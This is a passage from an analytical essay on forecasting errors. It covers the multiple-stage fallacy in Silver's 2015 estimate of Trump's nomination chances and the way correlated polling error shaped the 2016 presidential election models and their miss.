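The best defence of a flat 50 percent is that later hurdles may be harder. A forecaster can raise his estimate of a candidate's strength after each success and still keep the odds level, provided the hurdles get harder at the same pace. Silver did think they got harder, as his December note about the most difficult hurdles shows. But in the example, a candidate who reaches the sixth stage is almost certainly strong, so a 50 percent chance there requires a last hurdle that stops even strong candidates about half the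 time. Silver argued that party leaders would resist at the end, but he gave no reason to expect their resistance to grow at every stage by just enough to offset the evidence of Trump's strength from his earlier successes.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had already made the point about dependence in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* in March 2016, while the nomination was still open. He described a pattern in which someone lists stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. He thought this procedure could make almost anything look improbable, including things that go on to happen, and he attributed the problem to three errors.

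One mistake is to multiply the separate probabilities of the stages when the calculation needs conditional ones. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had done this. When Silver considered the delegate race of March to June, he probably pictured Trump as he saw him in August 2015, rather than a Trump who had already succeeded up to March. Yudkowsky added that even forecasters who try to give conditional probabilities will tend to set them too low, because people adjust their beliefs much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see it happen.

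Another error is to overlook alternative routes to the nomination. If a candidate can win it without passing one of the listed stages, the product of the stage probabilities leaves out those cases. Yudkowsky did not think this error had affected Silver's estimate much.

The remaining error concerns the size of the individual probabilities. People prefer moderate probabilities, and the resulting error grows with the number of stages. Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance and someone divides it into ten equally likely stages. Each stage then needs a probability of about 93 percent. A cautious person who never goes above 80 percent gets at most 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent, for the whole event. A sceptic can lower the result further just by listing more stages. Silver's result also depended on the number of stages. Bruce points out that the choice of six was arbitrary, and at 50 percent per stage,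 four would have given 6.3 percent and seven 0.8 percent.

Yudkowsky thought this error especially tempting for people who have read about overconfidence. To match the market's 74 percent in March, a forecaster had to give Trump roughly a 90 percent chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80 percent chance of then winning at the convention. Without a market price as support, anyone who published those two figures would have sounded rash. But a forecaster who never gives probabilities that high will always get a low estimate from multiplying a long chain of steps.

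The same preference for moderate probabilities can inflate an estimate when the list contains alternative routes to an outcome, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent routes a 10 percent chance, the implied chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. Adding routes therefore does not reliably correct for having listed too many hurdles.

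### Kaufman's defence of staged estimates

Yudkowsky advised against using the method at all. His harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people at death so that future technology can revive them, would work, rather than Silver's article. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can certainly mislead themselves with staged estimates, but that he had not and that the approach was generally good.

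His probabilities had been conditional from the start. For instance, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of his cryonics organisation are closely related, so he had estimated the chance of bankruptcy on the assumption that society survived. He had left out alternative routes because he thought them negligible, and had put the chance of physically reviving the frozen body, rather than scanning and simulating the brain, below 0.1 percent. He had wanted cryonics to work and was not looking for reasons to reject it. He had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up, and would have done so if the model had reached it.

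Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. An early version of his list had so many "other" categories that unnamed problems alone gave the project a 75 percent chance of failing, and he had since corrected that. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine that several surprising things have happened and to take in what they would imply, and he thought this was a reason to take staged estimates less seriously. He had tried to account for such implications when he gave a low probability to the simulation being too expensive to run, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

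A commenter under Yudkowsky's post tested this with Kaufman's cryonics figures, which gave about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, a likely explanation is that cryonics had become large and successful, in which case most of the later obstacles would shrink as well. A thriving industry would be a common cause of success at many steps, just as a candidate's strength would be in the nomination estimate. The commenter doubted that anybody could carry such an adjustment through some thirty separate probabilities.

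As evidence that the method works, Kaufman pointed to businesses that estimate how many potential customers will end up buying. They list the steps, estimate the share of people who get through each one, and multiply. He reported that this does much better than guessing the overall rate. It is a fair example of multiplication working, but a business can count how many of the people who reached the third step went on to the fourth, so its figures are already conditional on passing the earlier steps. Silver could not collect such figures for Trump, whose candidacy he could observe only once.

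In the same comments, someone who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used staged estimates all the time and that nobody there thought them inaccurate. That is one person's recollection, but Yudkowsky offered only two cases of failure, and one was a cryonics estimate whose outcome nobody knows. Several commenters also disliked the name. It leaves unclear whether the fallacy is dividing an event into stages or making the errors Yudkowsky lists, and a critic can use the label to dismiss an estimate without finding any error in it.

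The defenders are right about the mathematics, since the chain rule holds however strongly the stages depend on each other. Yudkowsky advises against the method because he thinks people asked for conditional probabilities will reliably give estimates that are too low. Kaufman asked for more examples on both sides before anyone called it a fallacy, which seems reasonable.

### What went wrong with the six stages

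A staged estimate can be too low because the forecaster multiplied unconditional probabilities, set the conditional probabilities too low, or included stages that were not necessary.

Some calculations clearly multiply unconditional probabilities. In the British trial that followed two infant deaths in the Clark family, a paediatrician took the chance of one such death, about 1 in 8,500, and multiplied it by itself to get 1 in 73 million. The Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* explains that such deaths tend to run in families, perhaps through shared genes or surroundings, so he should not have used the same figure twice. Silver's calculation is less clear because his wording also allows the conditional reading, yet both the Bar-Yams and Bruce write as if he had clearly assumed independence. Yudkowsky said only that Silver had "probably" pictured the wrong Trump, which is about as much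 as the text supports.

The argument that Silver's conditional probabilities were too low does not depend on whether he intended the figures to be conditional. He multiplied six figures together, and the product is correct only if they are conditional probabilities. They could have been too low because he used unconditional probabilities instead, or because he relied too much on the party to stop Trump.

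Silver's retrospective estimate of 10 to 15 percent requires a probability of about 70 percent per stage. The March market price of 74 percent requires an average of 86 percent for each of the last two stages, which Silver's scheme put at 50 percent. If those two stages are set to match the market price, his revised range requires only 61 to 67 percent at each of the first four. None of these probabilities is extraordinary, and a forecaster could be wrong by this much at each stage without noticing. Over six stages, the errors multiply to a factor of between six and ten.

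All of this evidence comes from after August 2015, from people who knew that Trump had done well, so it cannot prove that a better forecaster would have said 12 percent at the time. But forecasters could already have known in August that Silver's reasons for doubt overlapped, since a ceiling on Trump's support and resistance from the party would each hurt him at several stages.

The unnecessary stages on Silver's list mattered less. Trump lost Iowa and remained the front-runner, which supports the Bar-Yams' doubt that failure at any single stage would have ended his campaign. Bettors also thought he could win at the convention without a majority of delegates beforehand. But even if half of Trump's chance of winning the nomination had come from routes that bypassed a stage on the list, including them would only have doubled Silver's product, from 1.6 to 3.1 percent. Trump won with a majority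 of delegates, by the route Silver had laid out.

That majority also matters for the last stage. If party leaders had been strong enough to deny Trump the nomination in July, after he had beaten them at every earlier stage, they could probably have united behind one of his rivals in February. He could reach the last stage only if they had failed to stop him before it, and that failure was evidence about how much power they had left.

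## Autumn 2016: how the election models reached 71 to 99 percent

FiveThirtyEight launched its general-election forecast at the end of June 2016, this time with a statistical model. In *Donald Trump has a 20 percent chance of becoming president*, Silver (2016) wrote that the lesson of the primaries was to build one "instead of winging it". Several rivals also had models. By election day, 8 November, all the models favoured Clinton, with probabilities ranging from 71 percent to more than 99 percent.

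### Similar polls, different probabilities

| Forecast | Clinton's chance | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton Election Consortium | over 99% | state polls |
| HuffPost | 98% | state and national polls |
| PredictWise | about 89% | betting markets |
| Daily Kos Elections | 88% | state polls, political and economic conditions |
| The Upshot (New York Times) | 85% | state and national polls |
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | state and national polls, demographic data |

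UC Press' *Lost in Gallup*, a history of polling failures, gives the unrounded figures of 98.2 percent for HuffPost and 71.4 percent for FiveThirtyEight. The 85 percent comes from The Upshot's *Who Will Be President?*. PredictWise's figure is an inference. On election day, *Unskewing the Election* (2016) compared the published forecasts, including two unnamed ones that gave Trump 12 and 11 percent. Daily Kos Elections gave him 12 percent, so the 11 percent is probably from PredictWise, which The New York Times included in its daily scoreboard of forecasts.

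The forecasters had much the same polls, and Princeton downloaded its state polls from HuffPost's database. In Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016), Drew Linzer reports that his Daily Kos model had Clinton ahead by 2 points in Florida and North Carolina, 5 in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and 7 in Michigan. HuffPost had her ahead by 1.6 points in Florida, 1.5 in North Carolina, 4.5 in Pennsylvania, 6.2 in Wisconsin and 6.7 in Michigan. Linzer adds that every poll-based model's best guess was the same map, with 323 electoral votes for Clinton. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a better chance because it trusted the polls less.

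The forecasters broadly agreed on who was ahead and by how much. They disagreed about how far the polls might be off, and as a result their estimates of Trump's chance ranged from less than 1 percent to 29 percent.

### Princeton's four steps

Wang's program first found the median of the recent polls in each of 56 contests: the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the five congressional districts in Maine and Nebraska that choose their own electors. It also estimated a standard error for each median. *The Presidential Meta-Analysis for 2016* (Wang, 2016) explains that this estimate came from the scatter among the polls. The standard error therefore covered sampling error and disagreements between pollsters, but not shared polling error, which adds no scatter.

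Outlying polls had little effect on the median. *Slow train coming* (Wang 2016) notes that in early November one Michigan survey had Clinton 20 points ahead, while the median put her lead at about 4.5. The program calculated Clinton's chance of winning each contest from the median and its standard error.

Next it combined the 56 chances into a probability for every possible total from 0 to 538 electoral votes. Suppose Clinton has a 90 percent chance of winning a state with 20 electoral votes and a 60 percent chance of winning one with 10. The method treats the contests as independent, so her chance of winning all 30 votes is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent. Her chances of winning exactly 20, 10 and 0 votes are 36, 6 and 4 percent. Adding the other contests one at a time produces the whole distribution without simulation.

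Wang kept only the median of the compounded distribution, as a snapshot of the race. The distribution nearly always gave one candidate a more than 99 percent chance of winning, but he did not publish that probability. Using it as his forecast would have been the error commonly attributed to the 2016 models.

In the third step, the program moved every state's polls by the same number of points until the snapshot showed a tie. This shift is called the Meta-Margin. On 6 November it was 2.6 points in Clinton's favour, so she would lose if the polls overstated her lead by more than that in every state.

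The last step turned the Meta-Margin into a win probability. Wang assumed that the result would differ from the Meta-Margin by a single error that shifted every state equally, which amounts to perfect correlation between states. He drew this error from a t-distribution, which has thicker tails than the usual bell curve and so makes large misses more likely. The tails get thicker as the number of degrees of freedom falls, and Wang used three. In a comment under the Princeton Election Consortium's *Sharpening the 2016 Presidential Forecast* (2016), he said that he wanted to leave some room for a very unlikely event, and that there had been too few elections to determine the right number of degrees.

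### One number decides the result

With a Meta-Margin M and an assumed error σ, Clinton's chance is the probability that the error does not wipe out her lead. For three degrees of freedom, with x = M/σ, it equals

1/2 + (1/π) × [arctan(x/√3) + (x/√3)/(1 + x²/3)]

The table applies this to a Meta-Margin of 2.6. The last column shows what an ordinary bell curve would give.

| Assumed shared error (σ) | x | Clinton's chance, t-distribution | Clinton's chance, bell curve |
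|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5.20 | 99.3% | 99.99999% |
| 0.8 points | 3.25 | 97.6% | 99.94% |
| 1.1 points | 2.36 | 95% | 99.1% |
| 5 points | 0.52 | 68% | 70% |

The result depends on σ, and Wang admitted that estimating it was an exercise in judgement, "to put it mildly". His post gives the error as both 0.8 and 0.5, apparently because he corrected one to the other, and only 0.5 fits the published chance of more than 99 percent for Clinton. With σ at 0.5, practically all of Trump's chance comes from the thick tails of the t-distribution. His chance was one in 145 under that distribution, but would have been about one in ten million under a normal distribution.

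Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, gave several reasons for choosing a small error. In past years his final snapshot had been within a few electoral votes of the result, which he took to mean an error below one point. A separate check on the last six presidential elections gave an average miss of 0.6 points. His σ of 0.5, with three degrees of freedom, implies an average miss of 0.55 points, close to that record.

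But six elections give only six observations of the shared error. Even if such errors followed a bell curve, the true typical error could be almost twice as large as the observed one. Doubling σ to 1 point lowers Clinton's chance to 96 percent.

He also thought errors might not be symmetric, because past winners had tended to beat their final Meta-Margin. If so, the average miss would overstate a front-runner's risk of losing. He conceded that the sample was too small to be sure.

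Another of Wang's arguments has a more important flaw. He reasoned that unrelated errors cancel when the program combines the states, so any day-to-day movement in the Meta-Margin must be shared across states, and that following it over time let him see the effect of correlated error "without any regression". That works for changes that come and go during a campaign, but not for an error that is present throughout. If pollsters had missed the same kind of voter every week since June, the Meta-Margin would have been too high every week and its history would have looked just as steady.

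Until August, Wang had assumed that opinion could drift during the campaign with a standard deviation of 6 points, as it typically had since 1952. He then found 2016 as stable as the elections since 1996 and cut this to 3 points, which raised Clinton's chance from 78 to 92 percent on one of his two measures and from 86 to 95 percent on the other. One reader suspected him of overfitting, but Wang thought the best objection was that 20.5 percent of voters were undecided or backed a third party, compared with 9.5 percent at the same point in 2012. In earlier years with strong third-party candidates, opinion had drifted by between 4 and 14 points. By election eve there was no time left for drift, but the undecided voters had yet to choose.

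After an exchange with a reader, Wang accepted on 6 November that 1.1 points was a more reasonable error, which gives Clinton a 95 percent chance. He refused to change the calculation so close to the vote because that "would not be kosher". Two days later the Meta-Margin had slipped to 2.2 points, and *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016) put her chance at 93 percent under the revised assumption, the same figure the formula above gives. Princeton's headline figure on election day was above 99 percent, although its director considered 93 percent better founded.

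Wang did not think the difference between 91 and 99 percent mattered much. He wanted to help readers decide where to give time and money, and at either figure he considered the presidential race settled and told them to work on Senate and House contests instead. He may have been right for that purpose, but the other candidate's chance of winning is about nine times as high at 91 percent as at 99.

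Matching FiveThirtyEight's 71 percent chance from the final Meta-Margin of 2.2 would require a σ of about 3.5 points, seven times the value used for the headline probability. Wang had also tried 5 points, and wrote that he could see no precedent for an across-the-board error of that size against a front-runner.

### HuffPost's 10 million elections

HuffPost began by estimating a trend in each state with a Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. A single poll far from the others hardly moved the trend, but several in a row did. HuffPost (2016) explained in September that a candidate's estimate could move by at most about 1.5 points on an ordinary day. The filter gave more weight to larger polls, but counted any sample above 3,000 as 3,000 so that big internet surveys would not dominate. Where there were too few polls, the forecasters used the Cook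 Political Report's ratings.

They then widened the margins of error to allow for undecided voters. They assumed that a third of these voters would stay home and a third might move towards one candidate nationally, and they added the remaining third to each state's margin of error. In Pennsylvania, the filter gave a margin of error of 2.0 points either way, and the 4.8 percent of voters who were undecided added 1.6. The total of 3.6 points was a 95 percent margin of error, so the standard deviation was about 1.8. Clinton's lead of 4.5 points was nearly two and a half times that, which gave her a 99.3 percent chance of winning the state. Her chance was 99.4 percent in Wisconsin and 99.2 percent in Michigan.

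Finally, a computer simulated the election 10 million times. HuffPost wrote before the vote, "The random numbers are correlated across states since we know state outcomes are correlated". The forecasters took the correlations from the Democratic vote share in each state from 1932 to 2012. They also added a national polling error to each simulated election.

In the edition of HuffPost's forecast that gave Clinton a 98.0 percent chance of winning, she had 273 electoral votes in states where her published chance was at least 90 percent. Her chance in these states was lowest in New Hampshire, which had four votes, at 92.2 percent. If she lost New Hampshire and all five battleground states, she would have 269 votes, one short of a majority. If the state results were independent, the published chances imply that she would fall short of 270 less than once in a thousand elections. She fell short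 once in fifty in HuffPost's simulations, and shared error must account for the difference.

If all the states had moved in lockstep, Clinton would have fallen short whenever the common swing was large enough for her to lose New Hampshire. HuffPost's state margins implied a 7.8 percent chance of that, so even perfect correlation would have left her with a 92 percent chance of winning. A much lower chance would have required more uncertainty about the margin in each state.

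The published state chances leave out the national miss, where such a widening belonged. HuffPost acknowledged that the polls as a whole tend to miss by a few points each year, but it based the size of that miss on "the uncertainty in our average of national polls", plus an allowance for undecided voters. In the earlier formula for the error of an averaged poll, √(s²/n + b²), HuffPost was using a quantity like s²/n, which shrinks as polls accumulate, in place of the shared error b².

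Correlations based on state vote shares since 1932 may not show how polling errors are correlated. They reflect how states moved together or apart over eight decades, including the South's long shift from Democratic to Republican. Two states whose politics moved in opposite directions over that period can still have polls that miss the same kinds of voters in the same year.

HuffPost's defence of its confidence in the Midwest has the same weakness as Wang's reading of the Meta-Margin. Clinton had never trailed in its averages for Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, so HuffPost said its model had "no reason to think there will be disasters" there. A steady lead is good evidence against a random fluctuation, but hardly any evidence against an error present in every poll. HuffPost acknowledged this danger when it called Clinton's win nearly certain barring a catastrophe, a scandal or "nearly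 every single poll being wrong". Its final forecast (HuffPost, 2016) nevertheless gave Trump "essentially no path" to a majority.

### FiveThirtyEight's layers of error

FiveThirtyEight also simulated the election many times, but with larger errors arranged in layers. According to *Nate Silver wasn't wrong*, one reason it gave before the vote for rating Trump's chances higher than its competitors did was that all the polls might share a systematic error, which is the national layer. A reader commenting on Wang's June article described two more layers, errors shared by states in the same region and errors shared by states with similar populations. The remaining error was specific to each state. Wang complained that FiveThirtyEight published neither its code nor most of its parameters, so outsiders knew more about how the errors were structured than about how large they were.

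An invented set of sizes shows how such layers work. Let the national error have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and let an error shared by a group of similar states have one of 2.5, as does the error particular to each state. If the layers are independent of one another, the standard deviation for a single state is

√(3.5² + 2.5² + 2.5²) = 4.97

or about 5 points. The correlation between two states is the part of the variance they share. Two similar states share the national and the group error, which gives (3.5² + 2.5²)/24.75, or 0.75. Two dissimilar states share only the national error, and their correlation is 3.5²/24.75, or 0.49.

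Demographic layers let a forecaster represent an error such as polling too few voters without a college degree, which would skew the polls most in states where many such voters live. Princeton's single error could not represent this, because it moved Florida and Wisconsin by the same amount. The reader who described the layers still thought them a mistake, because he saw no disciplined way to choose them. The polls might be missing white working-class voters, Hispanic voters or both. He preferred to say that the polls as a whole might be off, and to work out scenarios for anyone with a particular theory. That is a fair worry about the group layers, but a forecaster who keeps only a single national error still has to decide how large it is.

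FiveThirtyEight also made its forecast less certain when many voters were uncommitted. In June, Silver noted that Clinton led Trump 43 percent to 36 in the national average. A 7-point lead would normally have justified more than the 70 or 75 percent chance he suggested for her, but Trump could win without taking any voters from Clinton if he gained enough of the rest.

### Three states that must all flip

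Suppose a candidate trails by 4 points in each of three states and must win all three. The polling error on the lead in each state follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. To win a given state, he needs an error of at least 4 points, or 0.8 standard deviations, in his favour, which happens 21 percent of the time.

If the errors are independent, the chance of three upsets is 0.21³, or about 1 percent. If they are perfectly correlated, one error decides all three states and the chance is 21 percent. Between these extremes, the chance is not a simple product, so the figures in the table come from numerical integration. This means fixing the error that the states share, calculating the chance of an upset in each state given that error, cubing it because the leftover errors are independent, and averaging over all values of the shared error. The examples of the biased coins and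 the strong or weak candidate used the same method, but the hidden fact in each had only two possible values.

| Correlation between any two states | All three flip | At least one flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 34% |
| 1 | 21% | 21% |

At a correlation of 0.75, the trailing candidate is ten times as likely to win all three states as with independent errors, even though the polls and the size of the error in each state are the same. The values in the last column fall as correlation rises, as they did with the coins, so correlation helped Trump in the forecasts only because he needed several states at once.

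If the correlation stays at 1 but the standard deviation of the error shrinks from 5 points to 2, an upset requires an error of two standard deviations, and all three states flip only 2.3 percent of the time. That is less than half the chance with a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.5. Princeton's headline forecast was an extreme version of this, with a perfect correlation and a very small error. A forecaster can therefore account fully for correlation and still be far too confident, because correlation determines only how the states share the error, not how large it is.

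### The argument before the vote

On 5 November Ryan Grim of HuffPost accused Silver of altering poll results to fit where Silver thought the race stood. Grim objected to the trend-line adjustment, in which FiveThirtyEight recalculated a poll after comparing it with earlier ones by the same firm. Political Wire (2016) quotes Grim calling this "merely political punditry dressed up as sophisticated mathematical modeling". According to The New Republic, Silver replied angrily on Twitter that he adjusted polls because "that's what works best empirically". He put Trump about 3 points behind and said that polling errors of 3 points were common.

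Grim's charge concerned the size of Clinton's lead, which explains little of the gap between the forecasts. If an adjustment had cut Princeton's Meta-Margin from 2.6 points to 1.6, with σ still at 0.5, Clinton's chance would have fallen from 99.3 percent to 97.5. Silver's remark about 3-point errors addressed the main disagreement, which was over how large the polling error could be.

Wang thought FiveThirtyEight's model leaned away from whichever candidate was ahead, and that HuffPost was probably wrong to see a bias towards Trump. The model had dozens of parameters, each with its own uncertainty, and the combined uncertainty was hard to control. He also suspected that it counted swings twice, once in the national polls and again in the state polls, which would explain why its forecast fluctuated so much.

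In the comments under Wang's post, a reader noted that FiveThirtyEight had given Barack Obama a 90.9 percent chance on the eve of the 2012 election. Another recalled that Obama's Meta-Margin had then been 2.3 points, slightly below Clinton's. If the design of FiveThirtyEight's model pulled every favourite towards 50 percent, it should have done the same to Obama. Wang suggested that polls were scarcer in 2016, which made corrections for individual pollsters less certain. Others pointed to the undecided voters. Under either explanation, the extra doubt could reflect the race itself and not merely the number of parameters in the model.

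As people were voting, a statistics professor extended the criticism in HuffPost's *I'm A Stats Prof. Here's Why Nate Silver's Model Was All Over*. He accepted that polls share errors and that a good model should allow for this, which makes an upset more likely. But he thought the effect was rarely huge and doubted that it could be as big as FiveThirtyEight's numbers implied. He believed Silver had corrected for pollsters and states separately, without adding the uncertainty these corrections bring, and had then drawn his simulations from a t-distribution to cover up the resulting overconfidence. His complaint about undisclosed choices was reasonable, but it was odd to single out the t-distribution, since Princeton's much more confident model used one too.

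Silver's central argument was that errors in state polls are highly correlated, more so than rival forecasters were assuming. Readers of Wang's site relayed this argument on 3 November and asked him to respond. Princeton's model already treated these errors as perfectly correlated, because it applied a single error equally to every state, but it gave too little probability to a large error. One of those readers made this point better, noting that the Meta-Margin stood at 2.7 points and that a systematic error of about 3 points was "nothing unusual", and concluding that a 97 percent chance could not be right. Quanta Magazine (2016) reports that Silver called the very high estimates "not defensible".

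Linzer disputed the premise just before the vote, writing that errors across states were "less 'correlated'" than people might expect, and cited 2012. In the fifteen closest states that year, Obama did better than his polls in eight and Mitt Romney did better than his in seven. The polls missed the margin by no more than 3 points in all but one of the fifteen. These results are evidence that the shared error was small in 2012, but they are much weaker evidence of how large it can be in other years, because one election provides only one observation of it. When the shared error happens to be near zero, the remaining errors are specific to each state and will split about evenly, however strong the correlation is over the long run. A programmer who signed himself @pakremp had built a version of Linzer's model with correlated polling errors, which was already online by 3 November.

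That day, another of Wang's readers ran a small simulation that separates the effect of correlation from the effect of error size. He entered FiveThirtyEight's published chance for every state, and Clinton won 77.2 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent in FiveThirtyEight's own forecast. He took the gap as a sign that Silver had counted uncertainty twice. But he mentioned no link between the states in his simulation, and if he drew each one separately, the gap of about 12 points is the effect of correlation, which lowers a favourite's chance of winning. The number is rough, because he warned that he might have mistyped some figures. Even without the correlations, FiveThirtyEight's chances for the individual states produced a forecast more than 20 points below Princeton's.

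## After the vote: how much of the miss was neglected correlation

Clinton won the national popular vote by 2.1 percentage points and lost the presidency. Trump carried Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million, after polls had shown Clinton ahead in all three. Forecasts that gave her a 98 or 99 percent chance of winning had the wrong candidate ahead in those states because the polls did, but the forecasters were responsible for underestimating how likely the polls were to be wrong. Judging the forecasters requires knowing how far the polls missed and how large a miss anyone could have expected.

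### How far the polls missed

In *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, written for a committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues measured the error in each poll's figure for Clinton's lead. The national polls gave her an average lead of 3.2 points, about 1 point too high. The typical national poll was off by 2.2 points in either direction, half the average error since 1936. FiveThirtyEight estimated her national lead at 3.6 points and HuffPost at 4.9, both further off than the polling average. Wang estimated it at 4.0 points, plus or minus 0.6, so his error was three times his stated uncertainty.

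The state polls did much worse. In the last column of the table, errors in opposite directions cancel, so it roughly measures the error that all of a year's state polls shared.

| Election | Average error, ignoring direction | Average error after cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.6 points | 1.9, favouring the Republican |
| 2004 | 3.2 points | 0.8, favouring the Democrat |
| 2008 | 3.4 points | 0.1, favouring the Republican |
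| 2012 | 3.5 points | 2.3, favouring the Republican |
| 2016 | 5.1 points | 3.0, favouring the Democrat |

The direction of the shared error changed from one election to another, but the size of past errors offered some guidance. Over the four earlier elections, the typical shared error (the square root of the average squared error) was 1.5 points. The 2016 error was twice that, which is unusual but not extraordinary. With only four elections, the true typical error could be more than double the observed one. The table also weakens Linzer's argument from the closest states of 2012, because that year's state polls as a whole had a shared error of more than 2 points.

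The 2016 polling errors varied considerably by state. Polls overstated Clinton's position by 6.5 points in Wisconsin, 5.2 in Ohio, between 4 and 5 in Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Minnesota, and 3.5 in Michigan and New Hampshire. The error was smaller in Florida, Arizona and Georgia, and close to zero in Virginia. In Colorado and Nevada, the polls overstated Trump's position.

In *19 Things We Learned from the 2016 Election* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari found that Trump's share of the two-party vote beat a poll-based forecast by about 5 points in strongly Republican states and 2 points in swing states, and matched it on average in strongly Democratic states. The errors in his lead were twice as large. Forecasts of other recent elections had not shown this pattern, so forecasters could not have learned it from past results. At most, they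 could have allowed for errors to be correlated across similar states, as FiveThirtyEight did.

Whether a 3-point error in every state would have been enough to defeat Clinton depends on whose averages one uses. On Linzer's, she would have lost Florida and North Carolina but kept Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, where he had her ahead by 5 points or more. With those three and the states she actually won, she would have won the election with 278 electoral votes. By Linzer's averages, then, she lost because the errors were larger than average in the states she needed most. Wang's final Meta-Margin was only 2.2 points, so a uniform 3-point error would have been enough to defeat her.

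The result also shows how far off the Meta-Margin itself was. Clinton needed Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and Trump's widest margin in the three was about 0.8 points, in Wisconsin. The Meta-Margin should therefore have shown Trump ahead by 0.8 points instead of Clinton by 2.2, a miss of 3 points. A reply to a reader on the Princeton Election Consortium site in late November gave the miss as about 4 points, somewhat more than the final figures support.

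### Why they missed in the same direction

The AAPOR committee found good evidence that many voters made up their minds late. About 13 percent of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week. They favoured Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states. If earlier polls had counted these voters as evenly split, their late choices moved the lead by

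0.13 × 30 = 3.9 points

in Wisconsin and by 2.2 points in Florida and Pennsylvania. That would explain more than half of the polling error in Wisconsin and about half in Pennsylvania. The national effect was smaller. Using exit polls, Gelman (2016), in *Explanations for that shocking 2% shift*, estimated that late deciders added about half a point to Trump's share, or 1 point to his lead.

A poll taken ten days before the vote cannot detect a decision made two days before it, so some of the miss was a real change of opinion, not a polling error. A forecaster still has to allow for such changes, because late deciders moved in the same direction in several states.

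The committee also had strong evidence that many state pollsters made no correction for having too many college graduates, who favoured Clinton, in their samples. Gelman gives an example of how much such corrections matter. When he and his colleagues adjusted one Florida poll for party registration, they found Trump ahead by 1 point, while others' estimates ranged from Clinton by 1 to Clinton by 4. He did not take the result very seriously at the time because it was only one poll.

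One popular theory was that Trump's supporters had hidden their choice from interviewers. Some respondents revealed only after the election that they had voted for him, but they may have decided late, and the committee found no evidence of hiding in its other tests. Gelman doubted the theory because Trump outperformed his polls most in states like West Virginia and North Dakota, where few people would have been embarrassed to support him. The committee thought changes in turnout had probably contributed to the polling error, though it lacked the best data to check this. Trump's name was also listed above Clinton's on every ballot in Michigan, Wisconsin and Florida, which gave him an advantage of about a third of a percentage point.

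To check whether a few bad firms were responsible, Linzer removed the two largest contributors to his database, SurveyMonkey and UPI/CVoter, which had supplied 29 percent of the polls, and reran his model. The results, which he reported on Votamatic, hardly changed because the remaining firms had made much the same error.

In battleground states, automated telephone polls did better than other methods, missing the lead by 2.7 points on average, compared with 3.8 for interviewers calling random numbers and 3.9 for online polls. HuffPost had excluded polls that called only landlines. Natalie Jackson, who ran its forecast, thought those polls had probably been lucky, since people with landlines tend to be older and more conservative and the 2016 electorate was more conservative than expected. The committee also attributed their success to that year's turnout. Including them might have improved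 HuffPost's forecast, but nobody could have relied on that turnout beforehand.

### What the forecasters blamed

Linzer blamed the polls. Averaged over states, Trump's margin was 5 points better than in Linzer's polling averages, compared with AAPOR's figure of 3.0, which is an average over polls. Linzer wrote that "no reasonable poll-based presidential forecasting model could have predicted a Trump victory". That is correct if predicting a victory means making Trump the favourite, since allowing for more error cannot put a trailing candidate ahead. But it does not explain why one model gave him a 2 percent chance and another 29 percent. Linzer did concede that forecasters, including him, should be less certain when as many as 12 percent of voters are uncommitted.

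Jackson took a similar view in HuffPost. She wrote, "The model structure wasn't the problem", and blamed wrong data in several key states. She called the result a black swan, an event so rare that nobody plans for it. Yet she admitted that she had trusted the polls too much because they had so consistently shown Clinton ahead, writing, "I assumed they would be right." This assumption is part of a model's structure, because a model must include a figure for how far all the polls might be off together, and HuffPost's was small. A shared error of 3 points was not a black swan either, given errors of about 2 points in 2000 and 2012. Jackson granted that Silver had been "absolutely correct about the possibility of systematic polling errors" in one direction, which is hard to reconcile with her defence of the model.

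Wang accepted more of the blame. In *Looking ahead*, published the day after the vote, Wang (2016) said he had misjudged the size of the correlated error by a factor of five and that this explained the gap between his 99 percent and the lower figures elsewhere. "Polls failed, and I amplified that failure," he wrote. In December, on the Princeton Election Consortium site, he added that his model's correlated error had been below 1 point and FiveThirtyEight's about 4, although the two sites had very similar figures for Clinton's lead. One of the two values he had given before the vote was 0.8, and five times that is 4, so his factor of five probably compares his model with FiveThirtyEight's and does not measure how far the polls missed.

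In the comments there, Wang also explained how the number had become so small. Earlier in the campaign his model had allowed 3 points for correlated error, and he had set this allowance to shrink as the election approached. That makes sense for changes of opinion, because voters have less time left to change their minds, but not for an error present in the polls throughout. Because Wang used one shrinking number for both, most of his allowance for bad polls was gone by the end of the campaign, when it mattered most.

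Gelman and Azari objected to blaming the polls at all. They thought an error of about 2 points in the two-party vote was no surprise given past elections, and that Wang had read the polls naively. But Gelman had also made a mistake while working with Pierre-Antoine Kremp (@pakremp), whose adaptation of Linzer's model gave Trump a 10 percent chance before the vote. When the two updated that forecast with estimates based on early-voting tallies, Clinton's chance rose close to 100 percent. Gelman (2016), in *Election forecasting updating error*, explains that the polling part of the model included correlations between states, although perhaps too weak, but the early-vote estimates had none because he and Kremp had treated each state's estimate as independent evidence.

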